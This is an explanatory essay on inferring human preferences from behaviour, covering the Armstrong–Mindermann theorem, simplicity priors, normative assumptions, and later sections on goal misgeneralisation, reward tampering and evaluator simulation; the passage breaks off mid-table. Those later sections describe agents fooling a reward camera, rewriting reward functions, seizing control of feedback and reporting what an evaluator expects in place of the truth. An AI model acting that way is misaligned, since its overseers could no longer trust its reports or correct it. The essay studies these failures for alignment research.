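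Suppose a dieter always buys fruit instead of cake in the shop, but eats cake whenever somebody puts it on the table. Most people would conclude that the dieter wants to be healthy and has trouble resisting temptation. An AI that agreed would help by keeping cake off the table. But the dieter may enjoy choosing fruit in shops and eating cake at home, in which case the AI should serve the cake. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue that preferring the simplest explanation that fits isn't enough to decide between such interpretations.

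### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each state between −1 and 1, and a *planner* $p$, which turns reward functions into policies. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Applying it to the reward gives the person's policy:

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

A pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with the policy if it satisfies this equation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the entire policy. Watching the agent in new mazes helped when the agent was rational, but it can't help here because the learner can already predict what the agent would do in them.

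At least five pairs are compatible with the dieter's policy. The four middle columns of the table give the reward for each action.

| Explanation | Buy fruit | Buy cake | Eat the cake on the table | Leave it | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Picks the better action in the shop and the worse one at the table |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Buys fruit and eats cake, whatever the reward |
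| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Always picks the action with the higher reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Always picks the action with the lower reward |
| Self-destructive | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Picks the worse action in the shop and the better one at the table |

An AI that accepted the weak-willed explanation would remove the cake, and one that accepted the greedy explanation would serve it. In the self-destructive explanation, the person wants to ruin their health and keeps buying fruit by mistake, so a helpful AI would serve the cake and also replace the fruit in the shopping basket. An AI that averaged all five rewards equally would have no reason to do anything, because each column adds up to zero.

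These five are only a sample. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. So when the planner is unknown, behaviour excludes no reward function, whereas the behaviour of an agent known to be rational excludes reward functions under which some other action would have been better.

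Probability doesn't help unless some planners are more likely than others. Suppose that we care only about which action the reward favours in the shop and which it favours at the table. There are then four possible rewards and four possible policies. A planner assigns a policy to each reward, so there are $4^4 = 256$ planners, and for any given reward exactly 64 of them produce the dieter's policy. If all planners are equally likely, then

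$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p) = \frac{64}{256} = \frac{1}{4}$$

for every reward, and seeing the policy leaves the odds between rewards where they started.

An AI that doesn't know the reward also has no policy that is safe under every possible reward. The *regret* of a policy is how much less it earns under the true reward than the best policy would. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for any policy such an agent might follow, there is a possible reward for which its regret is at least half the worst regret possible. This is easy to see when the negative of every possible reward is also possible. Let $M$ be the worst possible regret, and suppose it occurs under the reward $R$. Anything a policy gains under $R$ it loses under $-R$, so its regrets under the two rewards add up to at least $M$, and one of them must be at least $M/2$.

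Suppose the AI must decide once whether to serve the cake. The right decision gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives −1. If the AI commits to either choice, it risks a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever choice is right, and no other strategy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

One referee of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) objected in the conference's published reviews that this regret result was already in Everitt's paper and needed little work to transfer. The referee considered the argument about simplicity the main new contribution.

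### Why the wrong explanations are short

Theorems of this kind usually no longer apply once we treat simpler hypotheses as more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. For the results of a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list. A simplicity prior gives an explanation with complexity $K$ a weight of about $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit halves the weight.

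The indifferent explanation seems like the kind of cheat that such a prior should reject. But take the shortest program for any compatible pair $(p,R)$, including the pair the designers have in mind. Add an instruction that applies $p$ to $R$, which produces the policy $\pi$. Then add an instruction that wraps $\pi$ in a planner that ignores its input, and attach a reward of zero. The result is a program for the indifferent pair, which we can write $(p_\pi, 0)$, so

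$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p,R) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the added instructions. The program for a human being's whole policy would be enormous, and these instructions would be a tiny part of it.

The same construction works for the greedy pair. Its reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, and its planner is a short loop that finds the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with two changes of sign. The inequality holds for every compatible pair, including the shortest, so no explanation of the person's behaviour can be more than a few bits shorter than these three.

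The self-destructive explanation comes from a different construction. For any planner $p$, Armstrong and Mindermann define its negative by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. In other words, the negative planner flips the sign of the reward and then does what $p$ would do. If $(p,R)$ is compatible with the policy, then

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so $(-p,-R)$ is compatible too. The two programs differ only by a pair of sign changes, so their complexities are about the same. This holds even if the learner has somehow found the right description of the dieter's temptations. The same description, with its signs reversed, fits a person who wants the opposite of everything the dieter wants.

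Two pairs whose complexity is "about the same" can still have very different prior probabilities, because a difference of ten bits is a factor of about a thousand. The referee made a related complaint that the draft showed only that the degenerate pairs were among the N simplest, where N grew exponentially with a constant the draft did not bound. If sign changes take many bits to write, a simplicity prior could favour the dieter's health over its opposite by a wide margin, provided the self-destructive pair is the one that needs them. But the self-destructive pair could be the shorter one in a programming language whose basic operation is to find the lowest number, which would suit an engineer who minimises a loss function.

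Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. If only the reward has to be simple, the zero reward is the simplest choice, and if only the planner has to be simple, few planners are simpler than the greedy one. Requiring the two to be about equally complex rules out all three degenerate pairs, but it allows mixtures of them, such as one that treats a dieter as indifferent while shopping and greedy while eating.

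A prior could also penalise programs that take a long time to run. This seems to count against the greedy planner, which has to run the whole policy again for each action it considers. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid the penalty with a planner that checks whether its reward simply encodes a policy and, if so, runs that policy once. The indifferent pair doesn't need this change, since it takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Armstrong later remarked that two bits of information would be enough to exclude the standard degenerate pairs, but that slightly less degenerate ones would replace them. Designers who excluded all of those too would have more or less specified the right pair by hand.

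### Green, grue and the choice of language

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single digit 0 stands for the weak-willed explanation and every other explanation takes a billion digits. For any two languages, the complexities of an object differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other, but that amount can be arbitrarily large for some pairs of languages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like changing a sign or applying a planner to a reward take only a few bits. They acknowledge that there is no agreed account of which languages are reasonable.

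The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised an older form of this worry. Call something "grue" if it is first examined before, say, 1 January 2100 and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Generalizing from "green" would lead us to expect emeralds first examined in 2101 to be green, while generalizing from "grue" would lead us to expect them to be blue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, the puzzle shows that learning from experience requires distinguishing predicates that can be projected onto new cases from those that can't.

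"Grue" looks more complicated than "green" because its definition contains a date. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, considers whether the problem with "grue" is the date, the way the word is defined, or the unnaturalness of the property. But someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". The moral, according to *The new riddle of induction neutral and relative*, is that predictions depend on arbitrary aspects of the reasoner's language. Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched, because people have used it successfully in many past predictions.

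"Wants to be healthy" seems a simpler description of the dieter's reward than "wants to buy fruit in shops and to eat cake at tables", partly because English has a word for health. In a language with one short word for that combination and no word for health, the second description would seem simpler.

Looking at a new emerald in 2101 will settle the disagreement about emeralds. More generally, learners who start with different simplicity priors usually come to make similar predictions as they see more data, which is the standard defence of such priors against the charge that the choice of language is arbitrary. This defence fails for rewards because the weak-willed and self-destructive explanations make identical predictions about everything the dieter will ever do, so no amount of data can correct a language that favours the wrong one.

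### Is the right explanation longer than the wrong ones?

A learner with a simplicity prior would still choose the weak-willed explanation if it were the shortest of all, so the shortness of the degenerate pairs isn't enough to show that the learner would choose one of them. Armstrong and Mindermann also need the reasonable explanation to be longer than those pairs, which they present as a conjecture. A reasonable explanation, in their sense, is one that agrees with human judgements about what is rational. They point out that anyone who could state precisely what this requires would probably have solved the original problem.

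Their argument for the conjecture begins with how much detail a full account of human error would need. In one experiment, Dan Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an example of *anchoring*. Besides including anchoring, a planner must specify how strong the effect is in each situation and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

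They also argue that these details aren't already in the policy. People who observe the same behaviour disagree about which parts of it were mistakes. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied a puzzle about choice under risk, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer. The order of questions in a survey can also change what people say about their own values. So a specific list of a person's biases contains information about who made the list.

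Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, without success. They describe this as an indication, not a proof.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, replied that these arguments don't show that a degenerate pair is simpler than the intended one. Suppose that the shortest program for the dieter's policy works by applying a planner with a weakness for cake to a reward for health. To produce the policy, the indifferent pair would then have to contain that program, plus a few instructions to disguise it. A search through programs from shortest to longest would find the intended pair before any of the degenerate ones. The intended pair would be very complex, but only as complex as the policy itself. Evidence that human psychology is complicated therefore doesn't count against the intended pair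 unless something simpler could produce the same behaviour.

Kokotajlo also thought the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by applying laws to initial conditions, much as Armstrong and Mindermann explain actions by applying planners to rewards. Physics has degenerate explanations too. In one, the universe began as an empty void, and the only law lists everything that later happened. In another, the initial condition is the complete list of events, and the laws do nothing. Physicists haven't finished finding the true laws either, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding them.

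Armstrong answered that physicists mainly try to predict events, which corresponds to predicting the policy, and simplicity works well for that. If two theories make the same predictions, a physicist can use either. An AI can't treat two explanations of the dieter that way, because it will act on the reward alone, and the explanations imply different rewards. Kokotajlo objected that physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had been different, which requires separating the laws from the initial conditions. That is a fair point, but an experimenter can often set up new initial conditions and observe the result. No experiment can change the dieter's reward while holding the planner fixed, unless the experimenter already knows which is which.

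Armstrong's main reply concerns information about biases. Given a planner and a reward, one can calculate how far the person falls short of the best they could have done in each state. This is trivial for the degenerate pairs, since the greedy dieter never makes a mistake, the indifferent dieter loses nothing whatever they choose, and the anti-greedy dieter is wrong by the same amount every time. The reasonable pair gives a long and irregular record of human error. Armstrong compares a degenerate pair to a compressed file that unpacks into a picture, and the reasonable pair to one that unpacks into the same picture plus a second, detailed one. If the second picture is even partly independent of the first, the second file has to be larger.

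*Toy model of preference bias and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) describes a person bidding for chocolate at an auction where honest bidding is the best strategy. They value their favourite kind at €40 and the other kind at €30. Before each sale the auctioneer mentions either 60 or 0 at random, which moves the bid up or down by €10. The auctioneer also describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour".

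| Number mentioned | Bid for milk chocolate | Bid for dark chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | €50 | €40 |
| 0 | €30 | €20 |

Armstrong lists six explanations for the same bids. The bidder might prefer milk chocolate and suffer from anchoring. They might instead be fully rational, prefer milk chocolate, and get €10 worth of pleasure from naming a price close to a number they have just heard. They could also prefer dark chocolate but have a bias that adds €10 to anything called sweet and takes €10 off anything called sour. Choosing one of the six explanations takes a little over 2.5 bits of information that the bids don't provide.

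An experimenter could try letting the bidder choose the number. A bidder who enjoys naming nearby prices would choose 0, so that they could enjoy naming a low price. Someone who knew they were prone to anchoring would choose the price they meant to bid anyway. If the bidder chose their intended price, we could keep the idea that they are fully rational only by giving them another peculiar pleasure, and the anchoring explanation would look much simpler. Armstrong replies that it looks simpler because we already assume that people want money and may try to correct for their own biases. A learner without those assumptions could keep adding pleasures, and "people are always fully rational" would remain a very short description of the planner.

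Kokotajlo was not persuaded by the comparison with compressed files, and is right on the general point. The shortest program for an object often contains information that is hard to extract from the object, such as how the program is organised. Yet the program is hardly more complex than the object, because a few extra instructions will make it print itself instead of running. The intended pair could be similar. Its record of human error would then follow from the policy by the rule "find the shortest program for this behaviour and see which actions it labels as mistakes". Armstrong accepted that a simple route from policy to biases might exist, but counted the failure to find one as evidence against it. That evidence is weak, since no algorithm can find the shortest program for every object, and people could easily miss a simple route that exists.

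The evidence from disagreement between observers is stronger. If an American and an Indian observer attribute different biases to the dieter, the shortest program can agree with at most one of them, and being shortest is no reason to expect that it agrees with the dieter. Kokotajlo similarly suspected that once we have better theories of the mind, the simplest account of a person's behaviour will have many components, and people will argue about which of them an AI should respect and which it should correct. Kokotajlo thought that Occam's razor may well be insufficient, but that the paper hadn't shown it.

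Simplicity also seems to give the right answer in some cases. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a person talks about helping the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously, and gives to ineffective charities. This person might care about the poor and suffer from several unrelated biases, but it is simpler to suppose that they want to look caring, and many people would consider that simplicity good evidence. A reader of Armstrong's work made a similar point about hockey, where the teams swap ends between periods. Someone who describes the teams as wanting to score only has to swap the goals, while someone who describes each player's movements separately has to start again. If preferences save this much description across a whole life, the shortest account of a person may well contain them.

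That leaves the conjecture open. If the intended explanation is the shortest and each degenerate one is ten bits longer, the prior favours it over each of them by about a thousand to one. If it is a thousand bits longer than they are, the prior practically rules it out. Either way, the self-destructive explanation stays within a few bits of the intended one. Kokotajlo thought this too would be a problem for every use of Occam's razor, because anyone can add a double negative to any theory. But a double negative in a theory of the dieter reverses the reward that the AI will maximise, while one in a theory of planetary motion doesn't change the predicted positions of the planets.

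### The gap between "is" and "ought"

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of a problem in moral philosophy. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that facts about how things are cannot establish how they ought to be without some further assumption. In Armstrong and Mindermann's comparison, behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought".

The comparison isn't exact, because whether the dieter wants to be healthy sounds like a fact about the dieter, not a claim about what anyone ought to do. But calling it a mistake to eat the cake judges the act by a standard, and the recorded behaviour doesn't contain that standard. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong goes further and argues that there is no fact of the matter about what someone prefers. On his view, attributing preferences to someone means taking a stance towards them. The philosopher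 Daniel Dennett held a related view, that we predict people and chess computers by treating them as rational agents with beliefs and goals.

Armstrong was answering a reader who accepted the mathematics but thought simplicity could still distinguish a real person who competently pursues good things from one who incompetently pursues bad things. Armstrong attributes this intuition to humans having evolved to understand one another by empathy, which makes empathetic explanations feel simple even when they aren't. For thousands of years, "Thor is angry" seemed a simpler explanation of lightning than anything in physics, although a program that simulated an angry god would be far longer than the equations of electromagnetism.

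Someone who believes that the brain contains real preferences could reply that we should look for them there instead of in behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this reply using a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, and only one pair of cards would let Bob beat it, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. If she was thinking about the odds, she expects to win and probably wants the money. If she was thinking about Bob's confidence, she expects to lose and perhaps wants to flatter him by letting him win. Her action fits both of these opposite rewards, but the steps of her reasoning would show which is right.

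An agent's internal parts would reveal its reward only to someone who could interpret them. A program might contain a variable called `card_estimate`, but a brain has no such labels, and even in a program the name could be misleading. This is the symbol grounding problem applied to the symbols in a human head. Armstrong pursues the point in *Learning human preferences*. Suppose we have a complete diagram of an agent's internal parts, with the labels "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector" removed. We could put the labels back in several ways without changing the diagram. The simplest way may be to call nearly everything the action selector and reduce the preferences to a wire that passes signals along, which is another form of the explanation that the agent is indifferent to all outcomes. To do better, we have to build more of what we mean by "preferences" into the search, for example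 that preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs. How much we would have to build in depends partly on how the brain is organised.

### Normative assumptions and charity

In the 2017 essay *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong uses the title term for anything that favours one compatible pair over another and that observation alone can't supply. Armstrong writes that a learner can adjust its prior to include such an assumption or apply it as an extra step when it updates on evidence. Measuring a rational agent's behaviour in another maze can reveal something that was already true of the agent, but a normative assumption is an extra specification that helps to define what counts as the person's reward. We therefore can't test it against a reward that we know independently, and can only ask whether we accept the results.

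For example, we might assume that people's expressions of regret and satisfaction reveal what they want. Suppose the dieter says the next morning, "I wish I hadn't eaten that cake." Under this assumption, leaving the cake must have a higher reward than eating it, which rules out the indifferent, greedy and self-destructive explanations. If the dieter adds, "At least I bought fruit," then buying fruit must have a higher reward than buying cake, which rules out the anti-greedy explanation and leaves only the weak-willed one. Without the assumption, these remarks are just more actions to explain, and perhaps the dieter enjoys making them.

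Simplicity becomes more useful at this point. In Armstrong's example, a person receives either a sword or an iPhone as a present and only says they are happy when it is the sword. Even if we assume that this shows a preference for the sword, the person might want to lie about their preference and be so bad at lying that they always tell the truth. But if they also go to some trouble to get the sword on many occasions, they would have to be competent at getting swords and hopeless at lying about them, and we can use a simplicity prior to reject that explanation as needlessly complicated. Armstrong warns that the assumption about regret is only roughly right. For example, people say they love a present when a sensitive relative has just given it to them, and a full list of such exceptions would be long.

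A more obvious assumption is that people pursue their goals effectively. If we look for a simple reward that a person pursues well, we avoid both the zero reward and a reward that lists everything the person ever did. But we can then no longer recognise some mistakes, and we may pick a reward for something useful for almost any purpose, such as money, instead of for the things people want it for.

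People interpret one another without stating any of this. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, since the theorem applies to human learners as much as to machines. Philosophers of language had reached a similar view through a different argument. In the 1970s Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could understand a speaker of an unknown language. What the speaker says depends on both what the words mean and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Under Davidson's *principle of charity*, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right about the world, as judged by the interpreter's own beliefs, and then works out what the words must mean.

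David Lewis asked a more general version of the question in 1974. Given every physical fact about a person called Karl, what does Karl believe, what does he want, and what do his words mean? Lewis required an interpretation to make Karl's behaviour reasonable in light of his beliefs and desires, and to attribute to him, as far as possible, the beliefs and desires that someone with his history ought to have. In later work Lewis linked this to Goodman's puzzle. A charitable interpreter assumes that people expect emeralds to be green rather than grue, and that they want a long life rather than a long life with an exception for people born on a Monday.

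Davidson and Lewis hold that charity is part of what it means to have beliefs and desires, so an interpretation on which Karl wants the opposite of everything people usually want is a bad one. If they are right, the self-destructive explanation of the dieter is false, and Armstrong is wrong to say that there is no fact about what the dieter wants. But an AI would still need a form of the principle of charity that it could apply, and charity "by the interpreter's own lights" doesn't help an interpreter that doesn't yet share a human outlook.

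The principle also has two parts that can conflict. Being charitable about the dieter's rationality favours the greedy explanation, on which eating the cake was no mistake. Being charitable about the dieter's desires favours the weak-willed explanation, because it is normal to want to be healthy and odd to want cake only when someone else has put it on the table. Most of us choose the weak-willed explanation without noticing the alternative. An AI would need to know how to weigh rationality against normal desires, and it can't learn this from the dieter's behaviour, which is the same under any weighting.

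## What do trained systems pursue when two rewards fit the training data?

The results so far describe ideal learners, which keep considering every compatible reward until the data or a prior favours one. A real training run produces a single system that behaves in one particular way. Researchers can test that system in a situation where the compatible rewards favour different actions.

How much new data can help depends on the kind of ambiguity. When two features of the world occur together throughout training, such as happy people and accurate footage of them, designers can separate them by adding fabricated videos labelled 0. But no added example can rule out a signal reward, which is based on the label itself and equals 1 whenever the label that arrives is 1. It fits the accurate videos, the fabricated ones that arrive with a 0, and any other labelled example designers could add.

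### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a trained system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best-known uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels. In every level the coin sat at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so the goals "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

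Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The coin still had some effect on its behavior, since the agent missed it somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible.

They also trained a series of agents with different proportions of randomly placed coins. With random coins in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents missed the coin far less often, and higher proportions helped more. The agents had made this mistake even though the reward function was correct throughout. Reducing it took about 2,000 levels that further specified the goal, and someone had to realise that the coin could be somewhere other than at the wall.

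A few training examples that distinguish the two rewards aren't always enough to teach the intended one. In another experiment, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and when the cheese was moved, the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained mice with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The mice kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

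Sometimes it isn't even clear which behaviour would be the mistake. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted yellow things or lines, and the training rewards would have been the same either way.

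The CoinRun agent has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward. On 950 images from the game, the critic's predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far, so the same training run had produced a critic that assigns high value to the wall and an actor that goes right.

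*Minimax regret* training is meant to find the separating levels automatically, by favouring levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests it on mazes where the cheese usually lies in a corner or on a dish. All the training methods did well on ordinary levels. Policies that failed to get the cheese on the separating levels could still reach the corner or the dish, so they had kept their skills. Somebody still has to build a level generator that can produce the separating levels.

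### When a failure counts as a wrong goal

An agent that freezes in an unfamiliar level also scores badly, so a definition of goal misgeneralisation has to separate a wrong goal from a loss of skill. Langosco and colleagues do this by comparing two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$. On one, the system is an agent pursuing some reward $R$. On the other, it is a "device", which follows a fixed rule without aiming at anything. The probability of the trajectory under each explanation is

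$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d),$$

where the two functions $\eta$ are priors over rewards and devices. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

They checked the definition in a 20-by-20 grid. The calculation gave a 99.99 per cent probability of being an agent to a policy that walked directly to the goal's old location, and 7 per cent to one that had memorised a single route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere.

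The result depends on which rewards the prior includes. In the grid, each candidate reward was given for reaching a particular square. If the prior gave enough weight to rewards that specify every step of a policy, like the greedy explanation of the dieter, random wandering would also look like the pursuit of a goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior is hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

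Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a broader definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. Under this definition, a system misgeneralizes its goal when it is able to do the intended task in a new situation, perhaps after a little tuning, but its behaviour fits some other goal that also fitted training. One of their examples is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers showed it ten worked dialogues about expressions such as $j + o - 6$, each with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer asks for the unknown values and then gives the answer. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when a user asked it to evaluate $6 + 2$, it replied "What's 6?", which fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

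Shah and colleagues also found that agents can misgeneralise even when the training data contain the information needed to separate the goals. In a simple grid game, an agent earned rewards for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. Shields protected it from the monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone, even though it had been rewarded for apples and never for shields. It therefore collected fewer apples. Training on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, solved the problem.

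### The message and the thing it refers to

More varied levels help distinguish a reward for reaching a coin from a reward for reaching a wall, because the two rewards differ on some of those levels. They don't help when the unintended goal is the reward signal itself. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an ideal agent which learns about its goal from observations can never separate the message from what it refers to. If designers send a large reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

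Cohen and Hutter give a simplified version in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that says how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Let $b_t$ be the number on the box at step $t$, $c_t$ the number the camera sees, and $r_t$ the reward. The agent has two hypotheses about its rewards:

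$$H_{\text{box}}: r_t = b_t, \qquad H_{\text{camera}}: r_t = c_t.$$

As long as the camera has a clear view of the box, both hypotheses predict every reward correctly. But the agent can test them by writing 1 on a sheet of paper and holding it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. It receives a reward of 1, which is impossible under $H_{\text{box}}$. No test can favor $H_{\text{box}}$ over the other hypothesis, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera.

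The test is also a good bet for an agent that wants reward. Suppose the box would otherwise stay at 0.6 and the agent's discount factor is 0.99. If $H_{\text{camera}}$ is true, the paper adds 0.4 to the reward at every later step, for a discounted total of 39.6. Even if the agent loses a whole step's reward by testing, the test increases its expected return if it gives $H_{\text{camera}}$ more than about a 1.5 per cent chance.

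The agent is right that the camera determines its rewards, but it cares about those rewards, and its designers wanted it to care about the box. Cohen and Hutter argue that such an agent, if sufficiently powerful, would compete with people for all usable energy, because it could always use more energy to protect its camera. They assume, among other things, that the agent can interfere with its own feedback and has no strong built-in beliefs about details such as whether the box or the camera matters. A prior that ruled out $H_{\text{camera}}$ would prevent the experiment, but it would be extra specification. A prior that left even a little doubt would be fragile, because the agent could learn the same thing from a leaf falling across the lens as from the sheet of paper.

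Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, locate the gap in the inputs to the two sides' goals. A history-based agent knows only its own actions $a_t$ and percepts $e_t$, where a percept usually includes a reward. Its utility function $\tilde u$ therefore takes a history $h = a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$ as input, and for a standard reinforcement learner it adds up the discounted rewards. The designers' utility function $u$ takes the true states of the world, $s_1s_2\dots$. To compare the two, Everitt and Hutter replace the designers' utility with its expected value given the history. They standardise both functions, and then define misalignment as

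$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[u(s_1s_2\dots) \mid h] - \tilde u(h)\,\big|\,\Big].$$

The outer average depends on the agent's policy, so the same reward signal can be well aligned for an agent that leaves the camera alone and badly aligned for one that covers it.

A history includes the agent's own actions, so a utility function that used the whole history could give a low score to "held up a sheet of paper, then saw a 1". Adding up the rewards ignores how the agent got them. But somebody would have to supply that utility function, which brings back the problem of specifying the goal.

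*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an agent could raise its observed reward without doing its task. The agent could feed false information to the reward function, as with the sheet of paper, or it could change the function itself. A bug in some versions of Super Mario makes the second more plausible, since it lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves.

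One proposed remedy for changes to the reward function is to have the agent judge possible futures by its current reward function. Suppose a robot gets a reward for each diamond it brings to a goal area and a penalty for each rock. If it planned to maximise its future reward signal, it might rewrite its program to reward rocks, which are more plentiful. If it judged that plan by its current function, it would expect mostly penalties and have no reason to rewrite the program. It would also have no reason to accept a correction if its current function was wrong, unless the designers had allowed for that.

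### Does reward become the goal?

Cohen and colleagues assume an agent that plans how to get reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that training with rewards doesn't usually produce such an agent. Turner calls a system a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward.

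Turner's argument begins with what reward does during training. In the simplest policy-gradient method, which is the kind of algorithm the essay addresses, the parameters $\theta$ of the policy change after each action according to

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $G$ is the total reward that followed the action and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. A high $G$ makes the action more likely in similar situations. The reward is a multiplier in this update, and the policy need not contain any representation of it. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so. In Turner's view these would mostly be about rubbish. If the robot worked in a blue room, its training would fit the goal of seeing blue walls too, but few people would expect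 it to end up with that goal.

Turner answers the common objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If reward comes exactly when rubbish goes in the bin, a robot that cares about rubbish scores as well as one that cares about reward. Turner also thinks that a robot that already cared about rubbish would avoid the button, because it could foresee that pressing it would change its goals. In a comment Turner quotes, Quintin Pope pointed out that such a robot might still want control of the button, to stop people from changing its goals.

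Theorems show that certain reinforcement learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward, even if that policy is to press the button. Turner answers that these theorems require far more exploration than any real agent would do. Whether this answer holds depends on how likely an accidental press is and how long training lasts. If an untrained robot would press the button by accident in one episode out of a million, it has about a 1 per cent chance of doing so in 10,000 episodes, but is almost certain to in 10 million. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can understand what pressing it would do.

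An experiment by Shah and colleagues gives Turner some support. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert that knew the order. Its observations included its own past rewards. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went in a wrong order, the agent still followed it and was penalised repeatedly. An agent trying to maximise the reward it could see would have stopped. CoinRun also supports him somewhat, since even the critic, which was trained to predict reward, ended up tracking the wall.

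But these small systems do little planning, and Turner's case is weaker for systems that plan. AIXI, a theoretical agent, considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but doubts that real AIs will resemble it. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, mentions that the writer Gwern disputed Turner's conclusion for a broad range of algorithms. Much of the disagreement is about what kind of system AI developers will build. The argument about the box and the camera applies directly to a system that chooses its actions by searching for the plan with the highest predicted reward signal, but it doesn't show what a system will pursue if training has only shaped its habits.

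Turner's reply also does not show that the system will pursue the intended reward, since the CoinRun agent ignored the coin even though it was not a reward optimiser.

### When the evaluator supplies the answers

A form of the signal problem remains even if a system has no interest in reward. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that is rewarded when its answer to a question matches an evaluator's best guess. In one example, the AI says whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer checks its answers. An honest AI would report its own best guess about the code, while an *evaluation simulator* would report what the engineer would conclude.

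| The engineer's judgement | Reward for the correct answer | Reward for the simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 |

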